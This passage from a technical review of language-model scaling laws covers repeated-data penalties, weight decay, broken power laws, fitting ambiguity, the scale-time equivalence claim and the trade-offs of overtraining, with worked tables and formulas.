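| 250 million | 5 × 10^18 | 3.23 (280M, 12 epochs) | 3.17 (500M, 7 epochs) | 3.13 (700M, 5 epochs) |
| 500 million | 1 × 10^19 | 2.94 (390M, 8 epochs) | 2.93 (550M, 6 epochs) | 2.92 (700M, 5 epochs) |
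| 500 million | 2 × 10^19 | 3.02 (700M, 10 epochs) | 2.96 (950M, 7 epochs) | 2.88 (2.2B, 3 epochs) |

With 500 million unique tokens, doubling the compute made the model worse when its size and number of epochs followed either of the two older formulas. The loss fell only with the formula that includes a penalty, because it gave a much larger model and fewer epochs.

This is the opposite of the advice from 2023. Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to the constants E, A, B, α and β, which Muennighoff's team took from Hoffmann's experiments instead of fitting them to their own. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation in loss among the team's single-epoch runs, where repetition plays no part. Refitting the constants raised this to 99% and removed most of the discounts' apparent benefit. However, the 2023 test at 9.3 × 10^21 FLOP compared two models that were actually trained,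 and it used far more compute than any of the runs in the table, so the best advice at that scale remains uncertain.

In September 2026 Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the cost of repetition more directly. They trained models with 23 to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs and compared each with a model of the same size that saw the same number of tokens, all of them new. The extra loss, in bits per byte of text, followed a power law:

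extra loss = 0.0203·z^1.07, where z = R·N/U

This z is the same combination as in the overfitting penalty. For a model with 100 million parameters that makes five passes through 1 billion tokens, z is 0.4 and repetition raises the loss by 0.008 bits per byte. With only 100 million unique tokens, z is 4 and the increase is 0.09. About a quarter of the repeated runs with a suitable comparison ended up worse than a single epoch on the same text. No effective-data formula can represent this result.

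A second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as the same amount of new text. The average value of all repeated tokens fell to half that of new tokens after about 2.7·(D/N)^0.24 epochs, where D/N is the number of tokens per parameter. This is 5.5 epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and 10.6 at 300. The effective-data formula predicts about 25 epochs for every model.

The variable z also explains why earlier studies disagreed about whether large models tolerate less repetition. When every model trains on the same text, z grows with model size. In experiments of this kind, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the amount of text grows with the model, z stays nearly constant and the best number of epochs barely changes.

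For a fixed amount of text, Chai and Xiong recommend increasing model size and epochs at about the same rate until the loss stops improving. With 500 million unique tokens, they predict this happens at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. But they considered only runs with at least five tokens per parameter. In the table above, the run with 2.2 billion parameters had 0.7 tokens per parameter and reached a lower loss than the smaller models trained on the same 500 million tokens. The predicted limit may therefore apply only within the range they studied.

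The order of the text also affects the loss. Repeating one portion of the data several times before moving on to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spreading the repeats out, even though every count in the formula was the same.

### Regularization changes the law

A common form of regularization is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly toward zero at each training step. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how low the loss could go with only 200 million tokens of text and no limit on computation. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the number of epochs for each size. The best weight decay for both models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual value. With weight decay tuned for each size, the loss fell steadily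 as models grew:

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43, with N in billions

The constant 3.43 is the estimated limit for this amount of text, not the entropy of language. Kim and colleagues lowered the limit further with ensembles, which are groups of separately trained models whose predictions the researchers average:

| Method | Loss on new text, nats |
|---|---|
| Usual weight decay, best single model | 3.75 |
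| Tuned weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 |
| Unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models | 3.27 |
| Unlimited number and size of models | 3.17 |

The gap to the limit shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of models, as it does for model size. Exponents near 1 also appear in the variance-limited case that Bahri and colleagues described, where one resource is already plentiful.

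The usual method would need an estimated 5.17 times as much text to reach 3.17. That estimate relies on several successive extrapolations, and some of the curves have three constants but were fitted to only four points. Without any extrapolation, an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models matched what the usual method achieves with 3.75 times as much text.

An ensemble of eight models also needs eight times the computation to answer a question. To avoid this, the team had eight models of 300 million parameters generate text, then trained a single model of the same size on that text mixed with the original. This model reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best ordinary model of that size.

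In Lovelace's formula, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the penalty constant P by about 70%, but it also raised the loss of models that saw each token only once. Strong weight decay therefore helps only when compute is large relative to the amount of text. With 250 million unique tokens, it began to help at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP. At 10^19 FLOP, the best plan with strong weight decay was 1 billion parameters and six epochs, for a loss of 3.01 nats, compared with 3 billion parameters and two epochs, for a loss of 3.14, with ordinary weight decay. The best number of epochs thus depends on the training method as well as the text, and the constants in a law for repeated data hold for only one method.

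### Separate terms for size, training and overfitting

Bryant and Liu's formula was meant to cover all three gaps in Chinchilla's. With D again as the total number of tokens and U as the number of unique ones, it is:

L = E + (L₀ − E)·h/(1 + h)

h = a/N^α + b/D^β + c·N^γ/U^δ

The three parts of h represent a model that is too small, training that is too short, and a model that is too large for its unique data. L₀ is the loss from guessing uniformly over the vocabulary, so it doesn't need to be fitted. When h is small, h/(1 + h) is close to h, so the formula resembles Chinchilla's with an added term for overfitting. As h grows very large, the loss levels off at L₀.

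Bryant and Liu's overfitting term, unlike the penalty of Lovelace and colleagues, does not depend on the number of epochs, because the two teams defined loss differently. Lovelace's team recorded the loss at the end of training, while Bryant and Liu used the lowest loss at any point during it. A developer who saves copies of the model during training can go back to the best one, so extra epochs waste compute but do not make the result worse. A model that is too large for its data still does worse, however long it trains. Kim's results suggest that this, too, depends on regularization, because larger models kept improving with tuned weight decay.

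Bryant and Liu fitted their formula and its rivals to nine sets of runs and held back about a tenth of each set, either the runs with the most compute or those with the most unique data. One rival came from the creators of Farseer, the set of training runs mentioned earlier. It has nine constants and lets the effect of data vary with model size. These are typical errors in predicting the runs with the most compute:

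| Set of runs | Chinchilla's formula | Effective data | Farseer's formula | Bryant and Liu's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 2.3% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Repeated data, from the 2023 study | 9.3% | 8.3% | 9.8% | 6.0% |
| Overtrained models | 3.7% | 2.4% | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Farseer | 2.2% | 1.7% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| TinyStories, repeated data | 16.7% | 7.9% | 12.7% | 18.3% |

The new formula had the lowest error in 16 of 18 tests, though some of the margins were narrow. The researchers refitted every formula to 200 random resamples of the runs and reported that all 16 wins were statistically significant. But the resamples all came from the same runs, so they are not independent experiments. For the overtrained models, the new formula's error was 1.4%, but it ranged from 0.5% to 9.1% across resamples, and the formula beat the effective-data formula in 69% of them.

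The formula can also include the price of data. Bryant and Liu worked through an example, using partly invented constants, where a unique token became a thousand times more expensive relative to compute. The best number of epochs rose from about 3 to 1,250, and the best model became about 20 times smaller. The direction of the change is more reliable than these figures, because few of the experiments behind such laws approach a thousand epochs.

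### Power laws with breaks

All the formulas so far assume that each exponent stays the same over the whole range. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) drops that assumption and joins several power laws smoothly. With one resource x and one change of slope, or break, the formula is:

L = E + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

The constant d sets where the break occurs, and f sets how gradual it is. When x is far below d, the last factor is close to 1 and the exponent is c₀. When x is far above d, the factor is close to (x/d)^(−c₁) and the exponent becomes c₀ + c₁. Each further break adds a factor with three more constants.

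If c₀ is zero, the curve starts flat and then falls, as it did for Baidu's image classifiers. If c₁ is sufficiently negative, the error rises after the break. The formula can therefore describe overfitting and double descent, in which the error falls, rises and falls again. With enough breaks it can fit any smooth curve, so the evidence for it is its successful extrapolations and the finding that a few breaks are usually enough.

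*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extended this formula to several variables, which can include parameters, unique data, training steps, inference steps and settings such as the learning rate. A break in one variable can move as the others change. For example, the model size at which the slope changes may depend on the amount of data. Other terms describe a limit set by a single scarce resource, the harm from a badly chosen setting, and overfitting. The formula also replaces an error y with 1/(1/y + 1/M), which is close to y when y is small and never exceeds M, the worst possible error.

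The team fitted the formula to smaller runs and tested it on held-out larger ones. They chose the number of breaks by withholding some of the fitting data, and they started each fit from 20 random sets of constants. They compared the formula with Chinchilla's formula, the effective-data formula and three simplified versions of the new one. The new formula had the lowest error on 14 of 23 image-classification tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. On the repeated-data runs from 2023, its typical error was 0.8%, compared with 6.2% for the effective-data formula. On the Chinchilla runs, its typical error was 0.4%, compared with 1.7% for Chinchilla's formula. One of the simplified versions had a only slightly higher error on those runs, which also rounds to 0.4%.

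The main tests varied two or three inputs at a time, so they do not show that one fit can cover every input at once. The formula also has not been compared directly with Bryant and Liu's, which appeared in the same month. Both teams used the repeated-data runs but held out different ones, so their reported errors are not directly comparable. The effective-data formula, which both tested, had an error of 6.2% in one study and 8.3% in the other.

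### Coupling model size and data

In Chinchilla's formula, extra data lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the size of the model. The *Skaling* researchers at Meta tested this by estimating slopes directly from the Farseer runs, without assuming a formula. Extra data helped larger models more. They described the effect with one additional constant, k:

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

If k is 1, this is Chinchilla's formula. If k is between 0 and 1, extra data lowers the loss more for larger models. For example, if k is 0.4 and extra data cuts the data term from 1 to 0.5, the loss falls by 0.14 for a small model whose size term is 1 and by 0.22 for a larger model whose size term is 0.1. The outer exponent in Kaplan and colleagues' joint law had the same effect, but it also tied the exponents for size and data together.

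The team tested the formula on the Farseer runs and on a new set of their own, with these average errors:

| Held-out runs | Chinchilla's formula | With coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Farseer, larger models | 1.48% | 0.47% |
| Farseer, more data | 1.98% | 0.88% |
| Farseer, both | 2.46% | 2.31% |
| New set, larger models | 0.83% | 0.39% |
| New set, more data | 1.44% | 0.58% |
| New set, both | 5.17% | 0.70% |

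Predicting runs that are larger in both respects is the hardest test and the closest to what developers need. On this test, the coupling helped greatly on one set of runs and hardly at all on the other, but the test covered only seven Farseer runs and three new ones. On the original Chinchilla measurements, k was much closer to 1 and the two formulas did about equally well.

Coupling doesn't change how the best split depends on α and β, because the split that minimizes the sum inside the parentheses also minimizes that sum raised to a power. But the fitted α and β are different, so the recommended split is too. On the Farseer runs, the best ratio of tokens to parameters falls by about a fifth for every tenfold increase in compute, whereas under Chinchilla's formula it rises slightly. Slopes that the researchers measured without any formula support the fall. At ten times the compute of the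 largest runs, the two formulas recommend ratios that differ by a factor of about ten. On the team's own runs, however, α was larger than β, so the best ratio rises with compute. The direction of the trend therefore depends on the data and the models, and neither result provides a universal replacement for the rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

### How much a fit depends on the method

To fit a scaling law, researchers choose a formula, a way to measure its errors and a search program that adjusts the constants from some starting point. Li and colleagues tabulated these choices across the literature and found that many papers do not report them. Hestness and colleagues and DeepSeek's researchers, for example, did not name their fitting method. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) summarizes that survey as finding that different search programs can reach notably different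 constants even from similar starting points, and that different error measures can do the same on noisy data.

One reason is that quite different constants can fit almost equally well. As *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) explains, the search program then determines which set of constants the researcher reports. An invented example shows the consequences. Curve 1 has a floor of 1.70 and an exponent of 0.15, and curve 2 has a floor of 1.547 and an exponent of 0.12:

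| Resource, relative to start | Curve 1: 1.70 + 1.00/X^0.15 | Curve 2: 1.547 + 1.145/X^0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.700 | 2.692 |
| 10 | 2.408 | 2.416 |
| 100 | 2.201 | 2.206 |
| 1,000 | 2.055 | 2.047 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.826 | 1.765 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1.745 | 1.642 |

The curves differ by at most 0.01 nats up to a thousandfold increase, so a researcher with noisy measurements over that range could not tell them apart. After a further millionfold increase, they differ by 0.10 nats, which is more than the reducible loss remaining on curve 1.

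Lourie and colleagues found this problem in real runs. They fitted the same formula to several different samples of 128 runs, with models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The fits agreed near the data and extrapolated well to models about ten times as large, but their estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely.

Lourie and colleagues compared two transformer designs that differ in where they place normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network. If each design had its own irreducible loss, the fitted curves eventually crossed and the older design came out ahead, but if both shared the same irreducible loss, the newer design stayed ahead. The choice of design could therefore depend on which assumption was right, and the small runs were not enough to determine that. Lourie and colleagues favored the newer design because it did better near the measured range and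 was easier to tune.

The choice of runs also affects the fit. *Skaling* refitted Chinchilla's formula to only the low-compute edges of its grid, where small models train on various amounts of data and models of various sizes train on little data. The exponent for model size rose from 0.34 to 0.52 and the irreducible loss from 1.75 to 2.16. *Skaling*'s own formula changed much less when fitted to the same edges, and it predicted the largest runs with an error of 1.2%, compared with 14.6% for Chinchilla's. Similarly, the effective-data formula looked adequate partly because the fit did not include the runs in which repetition did the most harm.

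The training method can matter more than the formula. In small-scale experiments by Lourie and colleagues, lowering the learning rate toward the end of each run reduced the squared error of the extrapolated loss by 98%. Data cleaning is another source of variation. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied it in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, using over 2,000 models and 23 versions of their training data.

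### Flexible formulas and distant breaks

A formula with more constants does not necessarily predict better. On the Farseer runs, *Skaling* found that Farseer's nine-constant formula did worse than Chinchilla's at predicting larger models and datasets. Bryant and Liu found that Farseer's formula did better at predicting the runs with the most compute, and *Skaling* found the same in a similar test. The tests held out different runs, and *Skaling* suggests that the longer formula may also be harder to fit. Caballero and colleagues showed that a formula's structure matters too. Simplified versions of their formula usually extrapolated less well than the full one, even though they could in principle represent the same curves.

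Formulas that predict loss better can explain it less well. On the Farseer runs, adding k lowered the estimated irreducible loss, E, from 0.45 to 0.03. The researchers do not conclude that text is almost perfectly predictable. A smaller k makes the reducible loss fall more slowly, so the formula can fit a flattening curve without a high irreducible loss, and none of the runs is large enough to separate the two effects. E can then no longer be treated as an estimate of the entropy of text. Fitted breaks also describe a change in slope without explaining it, and a theory that predicts an exponent is hard to refute if researchers can always add another break.

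No formula solves the problem of a break beyond the largest run. Suppose that the exponent will increase by 0.1 at some value d of the resource, and that the change is gradual, with f equal to 1. The formula for broken laws shows how far the coming break has already lowered the reducible loss at smaller scales:

| Resource | Reduction in reducible loss |
|---|---|
| d/1,000 | 0.01% |
| d/100 | 0.1% |
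| d/10 | 0.9% |
| d | 6.7% |

At d/100, the effect of the break is far smaller than the usual noise between runs. A sharper break is undetectable even at d/10.

Caballero and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a task in which a network must determine whether the sum of four particular bits out of 40 is odd or even. The loss shows no visible progress for the first few hundred steps, then falls. Their formula predicted the fall from earlier measurements, but each measurement was an average over more than 100 runs. When they simulated the same curve without noise, as if averaging infinitely many runs, the prediction still succeeded only if the fitted points came close enough to the break.

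Developers cannot train a large model 100 times and average the results. Anyone who forecasts from a scaling law therefore assumes that no break lies between the largest run in the fit and the target, and a good fit to smaller runs cannot confirm this. Training models of intermediate size narrows the untested range, but each step closer to the target takes more compute.

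## 2024: the claim that a larger model is equivalent to longer training

In *Unified Neural Network Scaling Laws and Scale-time Equivalence*, Boopathy and Fiete (2024) argued that multiplying a network's size by some factor has the same effect as multiplying its training time by that factor, which they called scale-time equivalence. They suggested that small language models, which are cheaper to run, might match large ones if developers trained them for longer. This is a stronger claim than Kaplan and colleagues' formula for loss during training supports. In that formula, longer training can only partly replace model size, because each model size has a loss that it never gets below.

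The equivalence holds in a simplified mathematical model, and roughly in small image classifiers when they begin to learn. The scaling laws for language models contradict it. Under those laws, longer training can make up for a moderate cut in model size with some extra compute, but it cannot make up for a large cut.

### The theorem

The theorem starts from a very large model with P parameters whose output depends on only r combinations of them, so most changes to the parameters have no effect. A smaller network has p adjustable numbers, and changing any one of them moves all P parameters in a random direction specific to that number. The theorem assumes p is between r and P.

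Let u be the list of the r combinations that matter, K the matrix that calculates them from the P parameters, R the matrix of random directions and η the learning rate. Gradient descent in very small steps then changes u at this rate:

du/dt = −η·K·R·Rᵀ·Kᵀ·∇L(u)

∇L(u) is the gradient, which describes how the loss responds to small changes in u. The entries of R are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, so R·Rᵀ is on average p times the identity matrix. Putting in that average gives:

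du/dt = −ηp·K·Kᵀ·∇L(u)

Network size p now affects only how fast u changes. Each parameter pushes u in the same direction on average, so doubling the number of parameters moves u along the same path twice as fast. Its position on that path depends only on the product pt, where t is training time, so a network of size 2,000 trained for 100 units of time should compute the same function as one of size 1,000 trained for 200.

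The random directions do not average out perfectly. Their deviations grow as the square root of p while the average grows as p, so they matter less in larger networks. But an early deviation puts the network on a slightly different path, and the gap can widen as training continues. Boopathy and Fiete proved that, with probability at least 1 − ε:

gap ≤ (c₁/√(pε))·(e^(c₂pt) − 1)

The constants c₁ and c₂ do not depend on p or t. For a fixed pt, making the network four times as large halves the bound. For a fixed p, the bound grows exponentially with pt. Once pt is large, adding 1/c₂ to it multiplies the bound by about 2.7, and the network would have to be about 7.4 times as large to compensate. The guarantee is therefore weakest for small networks and long training, the combination the proposal for language models relies on. The actual gap can be much smaller than the bound, for example if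 both networks converge to the same minimum.

### Tests on image classifiers

Boopathy and Fiete first checked the theorem on a linear model with P = 1,000 and r = 3. The number of steps needed to reach a given loss was inversely proportional to p, as predicted.

They then trained two kinds of neural network on three collections of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), objects and animals (CIFAR-10) and house numbers (SVHN). The networks had six or seven layers, and their widths varied by a factor of 100. The training sets ranged from 100 to 50,000 images, and each run lasted 100 epochs. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which applies one learning rate to all parameters, and recorded how many epochs each network took to bring its error on new images below a threshold. In every setting, multiplying size by some factor divided the number of epochs by nearly the same factor.

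The threshold was a mean squared error of 0.09. With ten classes, the usual target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other nine, so a network that ignores the image and outputs 0.1 for every class already has an error of (0.9² + 9 × 0.1²)/10 = 0.09. The experiment therefore measured how soon a network began to do better than a constant guess, not whether a small network eventually became as accurate as a large one.

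"Size" in these tests was the cube root of the number of parameters. Boopathy and Fiete wanted p to represent the number of training examples that a network can fit, and a rough argument based on the network's width led them to the cube root. A network with eight times as many parameters therefore counts as twice the size. It needs half as many epochs to reach the threshold, but about four times the compute. For the six-layer network on MNIST, the widths they list imply a range from about 8,400 to 4.8 million parameters, over which the cube root varies only by a factor of about eight.

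Boopathy and Fiete also used the equivalence to predict the errors of larger networks from those of a small network trained for up to 100 epochs. On MNIST the predictions were close, especially for the size at which networks began to learn. They attributed the remaining discrepancy to the exact rate at which size trades off against training time, which they thought researchers could adjust for each dataset and model.

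The pattern did not hold with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter. As networks grew, the number of epochs first fell and then rose. Boopathy and Fiete suggested that Adam in effect takes smaller steps in very large networks. This matters for language models because developers usually train them with Adam or a variant. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay on training large models, lists simple SGD with momentum among the optimizers that fail at scale. Boopathy and Fiete did not test any language models and left that to future work.

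### Double descent

Boopathy and Fiete also used the equivalence to explain double descent, in which the error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as a model grows. The classical account covers only the first fall and the rise. A model that is too simple misses real patterns, and one that is too complex fits the noise in its training data. *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (2024) distinguishes this U-shaped regime from a modern one in which the model is much larger than the dataset. The interpolation threshold separates the two regimes. At this threshold, the model is just large enough to fit every training example, and the error often peaks.

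The conventional explanation is that a model at the threshold has barely enough freedom to fit the data, so small errors in the training labels change it drastically. Larger models are less sensitive to these errors. On this account, more training data moves the peak to larger models, and larger models need more data to get past it.

Boopathy and Fiete instead explained the peak by the order in which a model learns. They started from a linear model trained by gradient descent, in which each independent direction in the data has its own learning speed. After time t, a direction of strength σ contributes two errors:

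- **Signal not yet learned:** S·e^(−ησ²t), which shrinks with time.
- **Noise already learned:** N·(1 − e^(−ησ²t))/σ, which grows with time.

S and N measure the signal and noise in that direction. If the directions the model learns quickly contain mostly noise and the slower ones mostly signal, the total error rises before it falls. Replacing t with pt gives the same curve for model size. At a fixed training time, a medium-sized network has learned the noise but not yet the signal, while a larger one has learned both.

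This account makes three predictions that differ from the conventional one, and the experiments agreed with all of them:

- Larger networks should need less data before they generalize to new images. On MNIST, they did.
- Noise in the labels should keep raising the error of large networks, not just of those near the threshold. When the researchers gave 20% of the training images noisy labels, the extra error persisted or grew with size.
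- Larger networks should sometimes do worse even beyond the threshold. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the error traced a U-shape as size increased.

The experiments on label noise and the U-shaped curves used Adam, although the equivalence had failed with Adam in the researchers' own test. They chose it because it trains faster, which let them observe later stages of training. Those results may support the idea that networks learn noise and signal at different times, but they are poor evidence that size and training time are interchangeable. The MNIST result used SGD, but it would follow from any theory in which larger networks learn faster. Kaplan and colleagues had already found that larger language models learn more from each token.

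Double descent is also less relevant to most language models. A network can fit the noise in examples if it sees them many times. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* notes that 100 epochs were typical for MNIST, whereas large language models almost always train for fewer than four and repeat only selected high-quality text.

### Capacity and learning rates

The assumption that p exceeds r removes the main disadvantage of a small network, its lower capacity. A small network with more parameters than relevant combinations can give those combinations any values, so it can represent every function that the large one can, though it trains more slowly. The theorem therefore has no counterpart to the size term A/N^α in Chinchilla's formula.

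Boopathy and Fiete justified the assumption by noting that trained networks have many redundant parameters. That may be reasonable for recognizing digits. For language, larger models have kept lowering the loss over many orders of magnitude, which suggests that the number of relevant combinations is not small compared with the size of the models. Most theories of scaling laws also assume that there is always more to learn. *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, for example, predicts different exponents for model size and training time, so the two are not interchangeable.

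The theorem also depends on how developers choose the learning rate. In the equation for the average path, the learning rate η and network size p appear only as a product. Doubling a small network's learning rate could therefore let it catch up with one twice its size without any extra training. If developers set the learning rate in inverse proportion to p, the equation no longer depends on size. Training diverges if the learning rate is too high, but in the theorem's model the highest safe rate is also inversely proportional to p. With the best learning rate for each size, large and small networks would learn equally fast. Boopathy and Fiete used the same rate at every width, so their experiments cannot separate the effect of size from that of an unsuitable learning rate. They noted that their result applies to the standard way of setting up a network and might take a different form in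 others.

Other researchers have studied a setup called μP (maximal update parameterization), which adjusts the initial parameters and learning rates to the network's width. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) derives the equations for a two-layer linear network and shows that under μP they no longer depend on width. In *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (2024), as width increased, the loss curves of different networks began to coincide at the same training time, whereas scale-time equivalence predicts that wider networks will be ahead.

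*Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) reports that, under μP, networks of different widths had nearly the same loss early in training. On language and on ImageNet, the narrower networks then gradually fell behind, as one would expect if capacity were the limit.

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found that the loss curves of models of different sizes fall onto a single curve when each is rescaled so that both its compute and its loss equal 1 at the end of training. The models therefore learn in a similar pattern but do not reach the same loss, so the result does not show that a larger model is equivalent to longer training.

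### How many tokens replace half the parameters?

In Besiroglu and colleagues' fit to the Chinchilla runs, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens has a reducible loss of 0.157 nats. Limited model size accounts for 0.0815 nats of this and limited data for 0.0752.

Halving the model raises the size term to 0.104, so the data term has to fall to 0.053 to keep the total the same. Because the data term shrinks as the 0.366 power of the number of tokens, this takes 2.6 times as much data. With a quarter of the parameters, the size term is 0.132, which leaves 0.025 for the data term and requires 21 times as much data. With an eighth of the parameters, the size term alone is 0.168, which exceeds the original total, so no amount of data is enough.

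The table compares these results with scale-time equivalence. In the last two columns, the lower figures use the cube root of the parameter count as size, as in the experiments, and the higher figures use the parameter count itself.

| Parameters | Tokens, Chinchilla formula | Relative compute | Tokens, scale-time equivalence | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1.4 trillion | 1 |
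| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 1.3 | 1.8 to 2.8 trillion | 0.6 to 1 |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 5.2 | 2.2 to 5.6 trillion | 0.4 to 1 |
| 8.75 billion | Impossible | – | 2.8 to 11 trillion | 0.25 to 1 |

Under scale-time equivalence, a smaller model never needs more training compute than a larger one to reach the same loss. If the cube root is the right measure, it needs less, and training a tiny model for a very long time would reach any loss with the least compute. The isoFLOP curves of Hoffmann and colleagues contradict this, since the loss on each curve rises once the model is below a certain size.

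The smallest model that could match the original has about 10.7 billion parameters, or 15% of its size. This limit depends heavily on the constants. With Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants, which came from a faulty fit, it would be about 3.9 billion parameters, and half the parameters would need 1.8 times the data, a quarter 4.8 times and an eighth 28 times. *Time Matters* (Inbar and Sernau, 2024) found that neither set of constants accurately predicted the losses of its own small models, although the exponents carried over better. The exact numbers in the table are therefore uncertain, but any formula with a separate term for size implies a limit.

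The calculation also assumes that every token is new. In Boopathy and Fiete's experiments, the extra training was more passes through the same images. According to the laws for repeated data, repeated tokens eventually lose most of their value, so the exchange would be even less favorable for a developer without 29 trillion tokens of text.

No independent team appears to have tested scale-time equivalence since 2024. *Towards High-Dimensional Generalization in Neural Networks* (Boopathy, 2025), a doctoral thesis supervised by Fiete, aims in part to better understand double descent and scaling with training time.

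### Why developers overtrain anyway

Developers do overtrain small models, but they do it to reduce the cost of using them. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added that cost to the Chinchilla calculation. For a chosen loss, they looked for the model size N and number of training tokens D that minimize total compute:

6ND + 2N·D_inf

D_inf is the total number of tokens the model will process at inference while it is in use. Extra training tokens add to the first term once, while a smaller N reduces the compute needed for every inference token.

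In the example above, the model with 35 billion parameters takes 1.8 × 10^23 more FLOP to train than the one with 70 billion but saves 7 × 10^10 FLOP per token at inference, so it uses less compute in total after about 2.5 trillion tokens of inference. A model with 17.5 billion parameters uses less in total than the one with 35 billion only after about 66 trillion tokens.

Sardana and colleagues' own examples favor small models more strongly. They calculated that a developer who expects 2 trillion tokens of use could match the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model with 17% less total compute by training a 7-billion-parameter model on more data. With 10 trillion tokens of use, the developer could match a 30-billion-parameter model with 28% less compute by training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much data. These savings are probably too high, because they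 rely on the original Chinchilla constants, which make replacing size with data look easier than it is.

Meta trained Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. By Besiroglu and colleagues' formula, a model with 33 billion parameters trained on 660 billion tokens would reach the same loss with less than a fifth of the training compute. But the larger model would need four times as much compute per token at inference, so Llama 3 8B would use less compute overall after about 12 trillion inference tokens. This comparison extrapolates far beyond the training runs used to fit the formula and ignores differences in data and design.

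Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, extended the argument to models that attempt each problem many times. A smaller model can make more attempts for the same compute, which favors overtraining even more.

### Can scaling laws predict overtrained models?

Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments mostly used fewer than about 100 tokens per parameter, so their formula might not hold for models like Llama 3 8B. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues tested this in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), using 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They grouped the models by M, the number of training tokens per parameter. In every group, the reducible loss fell as a power of compute, with about the same exponent.

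The Chinchilla formula predicts this pattern. If D = MN, then C = 6MN², so N is the square root of C/(6M) and D is the square root of CM/6. With the same exponent α for size and data, the formula becomes:

L = E + (a·M^(α/2) + b·M^(−α/2))·C^(−α/2)

The constants a and b depend on A and B. Overtraining changes the factor in parentheses but not the exponent of C, so a given degree of overtraining wastes the same share of compute at every scale. If α is 0.35, training on 32 times the optimal number of tokens per parameter takes about 2.7 times the compute of an optimal run that reaches the same loss.

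Gadre and colleagues fitted the formula to five small runs, only one of which was heavily overtrained. They then used it to accurately predict the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens, about 640 tokens per parameter. Training that model took 300 times as much compute as the five small runs combined.

Sardana and colleagues went further, training a model with 150 million parameters on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter and larger models on up to 1,000. The loss kept falling throughout the 47 runs, but more slowly than the formula predicted after being fitted only to runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter. None of their fits matched the longest runs of the 150-million-parameter model well. The formula is thus reliable for several hundred tokens per parameter but probably too optimistic for thousands.

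De Vries had suggested that a model below about 30% of the compute-optimal size can never reach the compute-optimal model's loss. Sardana and colleagues found no evidence for such a critical size, because the loss never stopped falling in their experiments. But a loss can keep falling without ever reaching a given level. In the worked example, increasing the data for the 8.75-billion-parameter model from 1.4 to 14 trillion tokens would lower its loss by 0.04 nats, but no amount of data would lower it to that of the 70-billion-parameter model. Their experiments therefore do not rule out a critical size, and the formula they used implies one.

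### Overtrained models can be harder to fine-tune

Developers usually fine-tune a model before releasing it, training it further on a smaller dataset, for example to follow instructions. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that longer pretraining can make the fine-tuned model worse. They fine-tuned saved copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, from different stages of its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning on instructions, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on a test of instruction following than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on science questions. Across the standard tests, it fell to the level of a copy trained on 1.5 trillion.

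They attributed this to models becoming more sensitive to parameter changes as pretraining continues. When they added the same amount of random noise to the parameters of smaller models, those with longer pretraining lost more of what they had learned. Fine-tuning also changes the parameters, so it can do more damage to an overtrained model. Early in pretraining, the model improves faster than its sensitivity grows, but later the damage can outweigh the improvement. Smaller steps during fine-tuning limit the damage but can keep the model from learning the new task.

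The effect did not appear in OLMo models with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but it might appear in models of that size with longer training. These models were trained on at most about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 2,300 to 3,000 for the copies of OLMo-1B.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, blamed the falling learning rate during pretraining, not just the number of tokens. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, sensitivity stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose sharply once the rate began to fall. The damage from fine-tuning rose at the same point. They acknowledged this evidence is correlational. The learning rate is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Springer and colleagues found growing sensitivity in small models whose learning rates had all fallen to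 zero by the end of training.

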